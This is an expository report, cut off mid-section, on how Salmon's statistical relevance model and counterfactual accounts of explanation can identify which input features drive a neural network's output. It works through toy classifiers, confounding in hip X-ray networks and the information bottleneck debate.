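# Statistical Relevance and Counterfactual Accounts of Which Inputs Drive a Neural Network's Output

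## What it means for an input to drive an output

An artificial neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers into an output through many rounds of multiplication, addition and a simple nonlinear step. A training algorithm adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Hospitals use such networks to read X-rays, banks can use them to score loan applications, and chatbots run on very large ones. People who depend on an output often want to know which parts of the input were responsible for it, such as a patch of the X-ray, a line of the application or a word of the prompt. Researchers in explainable AI try to answer this, usually with a list of those parts, often with a number beside each.

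Philosophers of science have long worked on a more general question, which is how to tell which of the facts surrounding an event explain it. On a statistical relevance account, these are the facts that change the event's probability. On a counterfactual account, they are the facts without which the event would have been different. Both accounts apply to a network's output as they do to a recovery from illness or a car crash.

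### The network as a function

*Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained network as a function *f* that takes in a row of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a single number, the score. A network that classifies inputs chooses a class by checking whether the score clears a threshold or beats the scores for the other classes. In a deep network, *f* is a chain of layers, each of which feeds its result to the next, but we can ask which inputs mattered knowing only which x goes in and which f(x) comes out.

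Each x_i is an input feature, which may be a pixel, a token (a word or piece of a word) or another unit that suits the subject (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*). Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die, using features such as age and existing conditions. The network's output is its prediction, which is distinct from whether the patient actually dies.

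### The output, the world and the machinery

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact hip, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their fracture network scored 0.78. But other networks could predict from the same images which scanner model had taken them (1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79), and most such variables were associated with fractures. The researchers therefore built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly similar. The fracture network scored 0.76 when patients were matched on age and gender, 0.67 when they were matched on all recorded patient traits, and 0.52, no better than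 chance, when they were also matched on how the hospital had handled them.

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the network's predictions came mainly from patient and hospital variables. This conclusion applies to the test population as a whole, and the experiment does not identify which pixels drove the prediction for any one patient. Not every fracture network relies mainly on such variables. The same team ran the test on an earlier network by another group, and that network's score stayed at 0.99, though the team had fewer variables for matching patients.

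Suppose a network outputs "fracture" for a woman's hip X-ray, and her hip really is broken. The network may have given this output because of marks that a particular scanner leaves on its images. Her hip may have broken because she fell and her bones were weak. The scanner marks would then help explain the output but not the fracture. Similarly, researchers at Dartmouth Health found that their networks could "predict" from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. Something in the images drove those outputs, but it was not the reason the patients abstained.

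*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a chain with two links, in which the network represents the phenomenon and the explanation represents the network. Either link can fail while the other holds, so a feature list may accurately describe a network that represents hips inaccurately. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the related complaint that explanation methods by default explain the model, while their users often believe they have learned something about the world.

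Even the best possible network can depend on an input that is unrelated to the outcome it predicts. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good network has to correct each reading for the patient's age. Age therefore affects the output even though it has no bearing on who is ill. A list of the inputs that drive the output would correctly include age, but a doctor would be mistaken to read it as a list of risk factors.

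Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, are more hopeful about drawing conclusions about the world from a network. They think a scientist who trusts a network's predictions can treat the features it has learned as hints about a real-world mechanism. These hints need testing like any other scientific hypothesis, so the evidence for the mechanism has to come from somewhere other than the features themselves.

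Boge and Mosig also distinguish what a network has learned from how it works internally. Their example comes from particle physics, where researchers trained networks to tell signal from background. Performance hardly improved when the training data also included quantities that physicists had derived from known laws, but statistically removing the information about such quantities ruined it. The networks had evidently learned this information from the raw data, but the experiments gave no indication of how they had learned or stored it.

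A prompt studied by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, shows all of these matters side by side. They gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". One can ask which words of the prompt produced "Austin", and "Dallas" and "capital" are the obvious candidates. One can ask why Austin is the capital of Texas, which is a matter for historians. And one can ask what went on between prompt and answer. Here Lindsey and colleagues found internal activity that stood for Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". Texas is thus a real step in the computation, but the word does not occur in the prompt, and no list of input features could contain it. (Lindsey and colleagues call their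 internal units "features" too. In what follows a feature is always a component of the input.)

### Why relevance needs an account

We can always, in principle, explain a network's output by working through the calculation that produced it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, describe such an explanation for an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast tissue density. It lists every weight, the connections between layers, the value of every pixel, and the rule that an image goes to the most probable class. The classification follows by deduction. They count this as a complete explanation, though a very hard one to understand. It fits the best-known theory of explanation of the last century, Carl Hempel's, which holds that to explain an event is to give an argument showing that it was to be expected. In the deductive case, the premises must be true,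 the conclusion must follow from them, and at least one premise must be a law without which the conclusion would not follow.

The trouble is that the derivation mentions every pixel, so being mentioned in it is no distinction. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, showed with an example about a man called John Jones that the defect lies in Hempel's theory itself. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets it out in three lines:

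- All males who take birth control pills regularly fail to get pregnant.
- John Jones is a male who has been taking birth control pills regularly.
- Therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant.

The argument is valid, and we may suppose that its premises are true. The general premise has no exceptions and looks as much like a law as the ones in Hempel's own examples, and the conclusion depends on it. Yet the pills do not explain why Jones did not become pregnant, because, in Salmon's words, "Men do not become pregnant, pills or no pills".

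A defender of Hempel could deny that the general premise is a law, but would then need a principled test for laws that excludes it, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which someone explains that a sample of salt dissolved because it was hexed salt. They reply that an irrelevant premise makes an explanation worse but does not stop it from being an explanation. Salmon, by contrast, held that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". The reply by Erasmus and colleagues may be enough to show that complicated networks remain explainable, which is their aim, but it does not help anyone list what drove the output, because such a list has to leave out whatever is irrelevant.

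The same thing happens with networks. Suppose a bank's network approves every applicant with an income above some level, and the day of the week is one of its inputs but has no effect on the score. Then the network approves every applicant above that level who applies on a Tuesday. We can deduce one such applicant's approval from this generalization and the facts about the applicant, just as we can deduce Jones's failure to get pregnant, even though applying on a Tuesday had nothing to do with the approval.

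One remedy, Salmon's, is to require that the factor change the probability of the outcome. The pills fail this test because Jones's chance of pregnancy is zero with or without them. Another, which David Lewis, James Woodward, and Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed in different ways, is to require that the outcome would have been different without the factor. The pills fail this test too, because Jones would not have become pregnant if he had not taken them. Either test can be used to list the input features that drive a network's output, but the two lists might not be the same.

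### One output or many, a set or a ranking

Engineers have developed many feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a score for its share in the output. Zhang and colleagues sort these methods by technique. Some alter or remove a feature, for instance by covering part of a photograph with a grey square, and measure how much the output changes. Others compute the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. Still others fit a simple linear formula to the network's behaviour near the given input and use its coefficients as the scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 methods based on removal. These differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they then measure, and how they summarise the measurements for each feature.

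This family mostly lacks a statement of what the right answer would be. Haufe and colleagues point out that the inventors of LIME, a popular linear-formula method, never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm serves as its own definition of importance. If two methods then disagree about an X-ray, there is no standard for deciding which is right. This is the best reason for bringing in the philosophical accounts. Before choosing an algorithm, one can ask about a feature "Does it change the probability?" and "Would the output have been different?", and then judge the algorithm against the answers.

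A list of driving inputs may concern one output, which is called local explanation, or the network's behaviour over many inputs, which is called global explanation. For the critical-care network, a global method gives age a single score, while a local method gives it a new score for each patient. Samek and colleagues show a local list for a sample of concrete that a small network predicted to be weak. The sample's low cement content and low age counted towards weakness, and its large amount of blast furnace slag partly offset them. Another sample could get the same prediction for quite different reasons. Birth control pills matter a great deal to who becomes pregnant in the whole population, but they do not matter at all in John Jones's case, so one kind of claim should not be inferred from the other. From here on, this report is mainly about single outputs.

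Lists can also be either rankings or sets. A ranking orders all the features, usually by score. A set only separates the included features from the rest, and its members may matter only as a group, like two keys that are both needed to open a safe. One can turn a ranking into a set by choosing a cutoff, but a set does not contain the measure of degree needed to rank its members. This difference matters for any comparison of methods, because attribution methods usually produce scores. Counterfactual methods instead produce altered inputs that get a different output, and one can read off from them the set of features that had to change.

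### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a toy classifier on which both accounts can show what they do. It has three input features, here called *a*, *b* and *c*, each of which is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if

0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c ≥ 0.5

and 0 otherwise. This is about the smallest thing that deserves the name of a neural network: a single unit with three weights and a threshold. It has only eight possible inputs.

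| a | b | c | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

In the top row, the classifier received (1,1,1) and gave the output 1. The task is to explain which of the three values drove that output.

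## Salmon's statistical relevance model

Salmon's work on explanation grew out of a problem about probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* (2018), he followed his teacher Hans Reichenbach in taking a probability to be a relative frequency in a long series of cases. A single event has no frequency of its own, so to give it a probability we have to put it in a class of similar events, called its reference class. Every event belongs to many such classes.

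One of Salmon's examples is the chance that a man called John Smith will be alive in ten years. The frequency of survival differs between Americans in general, American men of forty-two, steeplejacks among those men, and steeplejacks among them with advanced lung cancer. It presumably stays the same if we narrow the class again to those with blue eyes or even numbers on their licence plates. Reichenbach had recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Salmon instead recommended the broadest homogeneous class, meaning the broadest class that no further property divides into parts where the outcome has different frequencies. The description of Smith's class therefore includes his cancer but not his eye colour.

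We must be able to apply the dividing property without first finding out the outcome. Otherwise we could split any class perfectly, into survivors and non-survivors. Salmon also rules out disguised versions of this trick, such as sorting draws from an urn by whether the ball's colour lies at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet, which just means sorting them by whether the ball is red.

### The definition

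On Salmon's view, a request for an explanation has the form "Why does this x, which is an A, have the property B?" We do not ask why this thing cleared up, but why this strep infection did. The question therefore supplies the reference class A. The answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, has three parts:

- the prior probability P(B | A), which is the frequency of B in the whole reference class;
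- a homogeneous partition of A, which is a division into cells C₁, …, Cₙ that do not overlap, leave nothing out and are each homogeneous for B, together with the probability P(B | A, Cᵢ) in each cell;
- the cell to which x belongs.

Salmon also requires that no two cells have the same probability. Groups with equal probabilities merge into one cell, and the explanation omits whatever distinguished them. John Jones, who takes birth control pills, therefore shares a cell with men who don't.

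*The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon's later history of the debate, describes a problem with Hempel's main example of a statistical explanation, a quick recovery from a strep infection. Most strep infections clear up quickly after penicillin, so treating a patient with penicillin makes a quick recovery highly probable and, on Hempel's account, explains it. But some strains resist penicillin. If the patient has a resistant strain, other true premises make it highly probable that he will not recover quickly. Two good arguments with true premises then have opposite conclusions, which cannot happen in deductive logic. Hempel responded by requiring the explainer to use the most specific relevant class that accepted knowledge allows, so whether an explanation is acceptable depends on what people know at the time.

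Salmon's model puts both facts into one partition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes for the sake of the example that treatment and resistance are the only relevant factors, which gives four combinations. Patients who don't take penicillin recover at the same rate whichever strain they have, and patients who take it against a resistant strain recover at that rate too. These three groups therefore form one cell of the partition. Patients who take penicillin against a non-resistant strain recover at a different rate and form the other cell.

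Suppose that the chance of a quick recovery is 0.9 for patients who took penicillin and had a non-resistant strain, and 0.2 for everyone else, and that each cell contains half of all patients. The prior probability of a quick recovery is then 0.55. To explain why a patient recovered quickly, we state these three probabilities, describe the two cells, and say that he took penicillin and had a non-resistant strain. If he had a resistant strain, we state the same probabilities but place him in the other cell, alongside people who took no penicillin, so his penicillin does not help explain his recovery.

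### Screening off

A factor can be statistically relevant to an event without explaining it. The philosopher Michael Scriven had pointed out that a sudden drop in a barometer reading is a good basis for predicting a storm but does not explain it. This looks like a counterexample to Salmon's model, since storms are much more frequent on days when the barometer drops.

Suppose that regional atmospheric pressure falls on one day in ten, and that a storm follows on 80 per cent of those days and 5 per cent of the others. The barometer drops on 95 per cent of the days when regional pressure falls and 5 per cent of the days when it does not, and its errors are unrelated to storms. A drop in the barometer then raises the chance of a storm from 12.5 per cent to about 56 per cent. But if we already know that regional pressure has fallen, the chance is 80 per cent whether or not the barometer drops.

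Salmon took the term for this from Reichenbach. Within a class A, a factor D *screens off* a factor C from an outcome B if

P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C).

The probability of a storm (B) is 80 per cent given a fall in regional pressure (D), and it remains 80 per cent if we also learn that the barometer has dropped (C). The pressure therefore screens off the barometer. The barometer does not screen off the pressure, because the probability of a storm is 56 per cent if we know only that the barometer has dropped, and learning about the pressure raises it to 80 per cent. Salmon's rule is that an explanation should replace a screened-off factor with the factor that screens it off. This rule removes the barometer from the explanation without requiring a definition of cause.

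The rule depends on the barometer being fallible. Salmon mentions malfunctions, tightly sealed houses and practical jokes by graduate students as sources of error. If the barometer were perfect, it would drop on exactly the days when regional pressure fell. All three probabilities would then be 80 per cent, and neither factor would screen off the other.

Some network inputs behave like the barometer. In the earlier bank example, the network approves everyone above a certain income and ignores the day of the week. If richer people tend to apply on Tuesdays, applying on a Tuesday raises the probability of approval. Having an income above the threshold screens off the day of application, because approval is then certain on any day.

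Facts outside the input become statistically irrelevant in the same way once the input is known. Suppose a network that reads hip X-rays outputs "fracture" more often when the hip is broken. The break is then statistically relevant to the output. But once we know every pixel, the probability of "fracture" is either 0 or 1. Learning whether the hip is broken doesn't change that probability, because the hip can affect the output only through the image.

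### The partition for a network

In what Salmon calls the ideal case, a class splits into one cell whose members all have the property and another whose members all lack it. He saw no reason to think every class can be split this way. Atoms of uranium-238, for example, seem to form a homogeneous class, although only a few decay in any given minute.

A trained network allows a homogeneous partition of its inputs, at least if its output involves no random draw (many chatbots pick their words partly at random). The complete input then fixes the output, so each input has probability 0 or 1 of receiving a given output. Shalizi's *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances* restates Salmon's construction in a form that fits this case. Two inputs are equivalent if the outcome has the same probability given either of them, and each cell of the partition is a group of equivalent inputs. In a deterministic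 network, inputs are equivalent exactly when they get the same output. The homogeneous partition therefore has one cell for each output, containing all the inputs that get that output.

For the small classifier with features *a*, *b* and *c*, the cells are {110, 101, 111}, where the output is 1, and the other five inputs, where it is 0. Suppose all eight inputs are equally likely. Salmon's explanation of why (1,1,1) got the output 1 then has three parts: the prior probability of output 1 is 3/8, the probability of output 1 is 1 in the first cell and 0 in the second, and (1,1,1) belongs to the first cell.

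This explanation is complete by Salmon's standard, but it does not name any features. His model partitions the inputs, and we need a further step to list the features that drove the output. An obvious way to start is to find how the probability of the output changes as we learn feature values one or two at a time.

| What we know | Inputs that remain | Of these, inputs with output 1 | Probability of output 1 |
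|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| a = 1 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| b = 1 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| c = 1 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a = 1 and c = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| b = 1 and c = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each of the three values changes the probability, so all three are statistically relevant, with *a* = 1 making the largest difference. But once we know that *a* and *b* are both 1, the output is certain and *c* adds nothing, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 together screen off *c* = 1. By the same reasoning, *a* = 1 and *c* = 1 together screen off *b* = 1. We can remove either *b* or *c*, but not both, because *a* = 1 alone gives a probability of only 3/4. Salmon's rule does not determine which one to remove.

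Salmon's measure of how far a class is from homogeneous is four times the variance of the probabilities that its members receive in the homogeneous partition. It ranges from 0 to 1. For all eight inputs it is 4 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.94. Among inputs with *a* = 1 it falls to 0.75. Among inputs with *b* = 1 it rises to 1, because half of them get each output. Learning that *b* = 1 makes the output 1 more probable but also places the input in a more mixed class. The model's definition does not determine whether this makes *b* more or less explanatory, which is a question about lists of features.

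The table also depends on how often each input occurs, while the partition depends only on the classifier's rule, so long as every input sometimes occurs. If *a* were 1 in nine cases out of ten, the partition would stay the same, but the prior probability of a 1 would be 0.675 instead of 3/8, and the probabilities given *b* or *c* would change too. Anyone who wants a list based on changes in probability must therefore choose a population of inputs, and a different population can give a different list.

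We could not write out the partition for a large network. An image of 28 by 28 black or white pixels can take about 10²³⁶ forms. Describing a cell as "the images that get the output 1" has the same defect as sorting draws by whether the ball is red. A useful description has to be in terms of the input, such as "*a* is 1 and at least one of *b* and *c* is 1" for the small classifier. Nobody knows a short description of this kind for a network that classifies X-rays, and there may not be one.

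Lehman (1972), among other critics, raised a similar objection to the model in general, arguing that scientific explanations cannot generally meet Salmon's requirement of homogeneity. A network meets it in principle, since nothing outside the input can divide the cells further. In practice, we often have only what Salmon called practical homogeneity, where we know that a class could be divided further but cannot divide it.

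### Improbable outcomes

Hempel required a statistical explanation to make the event highly probable. Salmon dropped this requirement and did not even require the explanation to raise the probability. In *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, a survey for AI researchers, Valentino and Freitas (2022) summarise his model as one in which the explaining facts increase the probability of the event. Salmon starts his essay with that view, but later in it he argues that it does not matter whether the probability rises or falls.

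One of Salmon's examples is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and only in a small share of them. He says the syphilis explains the paresis, even though paresis is improbable given syphilis. In another example, players use two biased pennies equally often. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Suppose the penny biased towards tails lands heads. Learning which penny it was lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, yet Salmon holds that we have now explained the result as fully as if the other penny had produced it. He sees an explanation as a collection of the factors relevant to an event, which may include some that made it less likely, rather than as an argument that the event would happen.

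This is easier to accept for pennies than for a network's output. The difficulty does not arise in the full partition, because every output has probability 1 in its own cell, but it returns when we consider features one at a time. The small classifier outputs 0 for (1,0,0). The value *a* = 1 is relevant to that output, but it lowers the probability of a 0 from 5/8 to 1/4, and most people would say that the output was 0 in spite of *a*. Salmon's probabilities show this, but a list of relevant features does not unless it also states whether each feature raised or lowered the probability of the output.

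A stronger complaint is that the same facts can explain an event and its opposite. A strep patient who takes penicillin against a non-resistant strain has a 0.9 chance of recovering quickly. In Salmon's model, the same three numbers and the patient's cell explain the outcome whether or not he recovers quickly. Salmon accepted this consequence. He thought that if the process really is random, there is nothing more to know that would distinguish the two results. His critics can reply that we have then explained why recovery had a probability of 0.9, but not why this patient recovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar possibility, that quantum mechanics explains the probabilities of events but not the events themselves.

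The complaint does not apply to a deterministic network when the whole input is known, since an input in the cell for output 1 cannot get a 0. But it still applies to anyone who knows only part of the input. Someone told only that *a* = 1 has the same explanation for the 1 that (1,1,1) received and the 0 that (1,0,0) received. So a short list of features from a long input may fail to explain why even a deterministic network gave one output and not another.

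### What the frequencies leave open

The most damaging objection to Salmon's model is that relevance and screening off do not capture causes. Salmon hoped they would, but philosophers and statisticians have since shown otherwise. In the barometer example, falling pressure causes both the drop in the barometer and the storm. If instead the barometer changed the air pressure and the air pressure caused the storm, the pressure would still screen off the barometer from the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a common cause and a causal chain of this kind imply the same relevance relations, under the usual assumption connecting causes with probabilities. Frequencies alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

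Papineau (1978) discusses the suggestion that smoking is associated with lung cancer only because a genetic predisposition to the cancer also disposes people to smoke. If the association disappeared when we divided people by predisposition, we would stop believing that smoking causes lung cancer. Papineau asks why frequencies should change our beliefs about causes in this way.

We know that a network's input influences its output, and not the reverse, because engineers built the network to compute the output from the input. But this influence passes through intermediate layers, which creates a problem for the screening-off rule. Salmon observes that in a causal process later events generally screen off earlier ones. In a deep network, the values in the last layer before the output determine the output, so they screen off every input feature. Applied without restriction, the rule would remove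 all the input features from the explanation and leave only that layer. To get a list of inputs, we have to decide beforehand that only inputs may appear on it.

Frequencies can also fail to show which inputs a network uses. Suppose that in all the available data *b* and *c* have the same value, so that only 000, 011, 100 and 111 occur. The small classifier gives a 1 to 111 and a 0 to the rest. Now consider a second classifier, which outputs 1 if

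0.4a + 0.2b + 0c ≥ 0.5.

The second classifier gives the same outputs as the first on all four inputs, so every probability we could calculate from the data is the same for both. If the four inputs are equally frequent, *c* = 1 raises the probability of an output of 1 from 1/4 to 1/2 for both classifiers, even though the second multiplies *c* by zero. Screening off does not reveal this difference, because once we know either *b* or *c*, the other adds no information, as with the storm and two perfect barometers.

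We can distinguish the two classifiers by testing them on an input that is not in the data. On (1,0,1), the original outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Salmon needed a similar step for an example in which two actors fall ill after sharing a meal of spoiled food, and the theatre cancels the play. Even for someone who knows about the meal, the cancellation is further evidence that the actors are ill, so the meal does not screen off the cancellation in the observed frequencies. "At this point experiment must be admitted," Salmon writes. The theatre could perform with substitutes, or cancel while everyone is well. Under such arrangements, the meal does screen off the cancellation.

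Shalizi notes that Salmon understood the difference between observing that a factor has some value and setting it to that value, but that his formulas do not express this difference. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt later rebuilt the partition using values that an experimenter sets, and Shalizi reports that the theory still holds almost unchanged.

### Salmon's turn to causal processes

In 1971 Salmon wrote that he would have serious misgivings about his model if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms. By 1984 he had given up on such an analysis and based his account of explanation on physical processes instead. In this later theory, a causal process is one that can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because if we distort it at one spot by changing the light there, the distortion does not travel with the shadow. Two causal processes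 interact when they meet and both stay changed afterwards, as when two cars collide. We explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led up to it.

This theory distinguishes the barometer from the air pressure because no causal process runs from the barometer to the storm. It also relies on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened under different conditions. For example, a baseball that nobody ever scuffs is still a causal process because it would carry a scuff if it had one. Salmon distrusted counterfactuals, but he accepted these at first because experiments can test them fairly directly. He later tried to do without them.

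Tracing causal processes, however, does not narrow down the input features enough. When John Jones takes his wife's birth control pills, a causal process carries their ingredients into his blood, but they are irrelevant to his not becoming pregnant. Similarly, in a typical image network, almost every pixel has some path through the weights to the output, so tracing these paths selects nearly the whole image, including the many pixels whose values could have been different without affecting the classification.

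## Turning statistical relevance into a list of features

Salmon's partition does not single out features. Statisticians know the partition by another name, which connects it to a theory of how deep networks learn. That theory does not produce a list of features either, but several methods for listing features use the same measure of information.

### Minimal sufficient statistics

Suppose we toss a coin ten times to estimate how often it lands heads. We need only the number of heads, not the order of the tosses. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because once we know it, we can learn nothing more from the rest of the data about the quantity we are estimating. The full record of the tosses is also sufficient, but it contains more than we need. A *minimal* sufficient statistic is one we can compute from any other sufficient statistic, so it discards as much as possible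 without losing relevant information.

Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, proved that Salmon's homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. To sketch the proof, let X be the input, Y the outcome to be explained, and T(x) the cell of the partition containing x.

- *T is sufficient.* All the inputs in a cell give Y the same probability, so P(Y | x) = P(Y | T(x)). Once we know the cell, further details of the input are irrelevant.
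- *T is minimal.* Let S be any other sufficient statistic, and suppose S(x) = S(x′). Then P(Y | x) = P(Y | S(x)) = P(Y | x′). Salmon does not allow two cells with the same probability, so x and x′ lie in the same cell. Knowing S is therefore enough to work out T.
- *Any minimal sufficient statistic is T.* Because it is sufficient, each of its groups is homogeneous. Because it is minimal, we can work it out from T, so it cannot separate two inputs that T puts together.

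For the small classifier, the weighted sum is a sufficient statistic for the output and takes six values. The minimal sufficient statistic is the output itself, which takes two values.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, had already stated that Salmon's construction is the minimal sufficient partition, though they left the proofs for another publication. They thought nobody had noticed this before because Salmon was trying to analyse causation rather than summarise data.

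### The information bottleneck

Salmon's partition preserves every difference in probability, however small. Suppose three hospitals treat equal numbers of patients, and the chance of recovery is 0.90 at the first, 0.89 at the second and 0.20 at the third. The partition has three cells, although for most purposes we would merge the first two hospitals.

The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced, allows such mergers. It relies on mutual information, written I(X;T), which measures in bits how much we learn about one variable on average by learning the other. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and the mutual information is zero if the variables are independent. The method looks for the summary T of the input X that minimises

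I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term measures how much detail the summary keeps about the input, and I(T;Y) measures how well the summary predicts the outcome. To save one bit of detail, we accept a loss of up to 1/β bits of prediction. In the hospital example, the method merges the first two hospitals unless β is in the thousands. As β grows without limit, the solution becomes Salmon's partition. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that any particular value of β is an ad hoc choice.

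Tishby and Zaslavsky later proposed that each layer of a deep network is a summary of this kind. They wanted to explain why networks generalise to inputs they were not trained on, even though many have enough weights to memorise all their training examples. If training removes details of the input that are irrelevant to the right answer, the network has less to memorise. In this theory Y is usually the true label, such as whether the hip is broken, not the network's output.

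Even if the theory is correct, it does not give us a list of features. The summary T is the state of a whole layer, and mutual information is an average over all inputs, so the theory measures how much information about the input a layer keeps, but not which pixels mattered in one X-ray. Replacing the label with the network's own output does not help. The input fixes the output, so for any β above 1 the output itself is a best summary, and for any β below 1 it is best to keep nothing. Räz describes the theory's explanations as general, mathematical and "subcausal", which suits a theory of learning better than a question about a single output.

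### Do networks compress their inputs?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured these quantities during training. They reported that the layers gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then slowly lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. According to the theory, the networks were able to generalise because of this second phase.

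Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. They then changed only the function used by the network's units, replacing tanh, a curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, with ReLU. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, and engineers use it more often. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. The same thing happened in larger networks trained to read handwritten digits.

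They attribute most of the compression to how it was measured. In a network with continuous values and no randomness, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is generally infinite. To get a finite number, researchers sort each unit's values into bins, such as 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, the values of tanh units pile up in the two end bins, and the measured information falls. ReLU values have no upper limit, so they keep spreading out.

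Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks generalised well without compressing, while tanh networks trained on less data compressed even as they overfitted. One of their results does support the original intuition. When 70 of a network's 100 inputs were pure noise, training eventually reduced the network's information about those 70, although its information about the input as a whole did not fall. This comes close to a list of irrelevant features, but the experimenters had to know in advance which inputs were noise.

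Researchers still disagree about the compression phase. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the measured compression is often geometric, meaning that the layer's states move closer together but don't necessarily lose information. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found compression with ReLU and four other activation functions, but only after redefining the quantity that networks are supposed to compress. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, reported both phases when training a language model with 7 billion weights, but little late compression in smaller models. Their measure groups a layer's states by direction and mostly concerns single tokens, so it also depends on choices about what to count. Spiridonov,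 Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, still describe the field's results as heavily dependent on the estimation method.

The theoretical case for compression is stronger now than it was in 2019, but narrower. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) proved that limiting the information in a layer is one way to limit a network's errors on new data, though not a necessary one. Their proof needs an extra term for how much the trained layers depend on the training set. The term is needed because, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, layers that have memorised the training examples can otherwise still count as compressed. So compression of the right kind can help a network generalise, but it does not explain why networks in general do so.

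### Testing each feature alone

The simplest way to get a list is to run the network on a sample of inputs and test whether each feature is associated with the output. Mutual information is a better measure for this than correlation, which detects only linear relationships. For the small classifier, with all eight inputs equally likely, *a* carries 0.549 bits of information about the output, while *b* and *c* carry 0.049 bits each, so *a* ranks far ahead. The test needs only a sample of inputs and their outputs, so we never have to feed the network unusual inputs.

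The three figures add up to about 0.65 bits, but the uncertainty in the output is 0.954 bits. The remaining 0.31 bits appear only when we consider features in combination, and in some networks this is true of all the information.

The standard example is exclusive-or. It has two features, *a* and *b*, and the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
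| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four inputs are equally likely, the probability of a 1 is 1/2. It is still 1/2 if we learn only that *a* = 1, or only that *b* = 1. Each feature alone carries no information about the output, although the two together determine it. A list made by testing each feature alone for statistical relevance would therefore be empty, even though flipping either feature changes the output for all four inputs.

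Salmon's partition is correct in this case because it puts 01 and 10 in one cell and 00 and 11 in the other. The mistake comes from trying to recover the partition one feature at a time. Testing pairs would work here, but the example extends to any number of features. If the output is 1 when an odd number of *n* features are 1, every group of fewer than *n* features is irrelevant.

The irrelevance also depends on the inputs being perfectly balanced. Suppose *a* is 1 in 60 per cent of cases and *b* is still 1 in half of all cases. Learning that *b* = 1 then lowers the probability that the output is 1 from 0.5 to 0.4, so *b* becomes relevant even though the network has not changed.

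Testing each feature on its own can also produce the opposite error of listing a feature that the network ignores. In the bank example, people who apply on a Tuesday tend to be rich, so the day of the week gets onto the list.

### Testing a feature given other facts

Both errors suggest testing each feature while holding the others fixed. On this test, a feature is relevant if

P(Y | this feature and all the others) ≠ P(Y | all the others)

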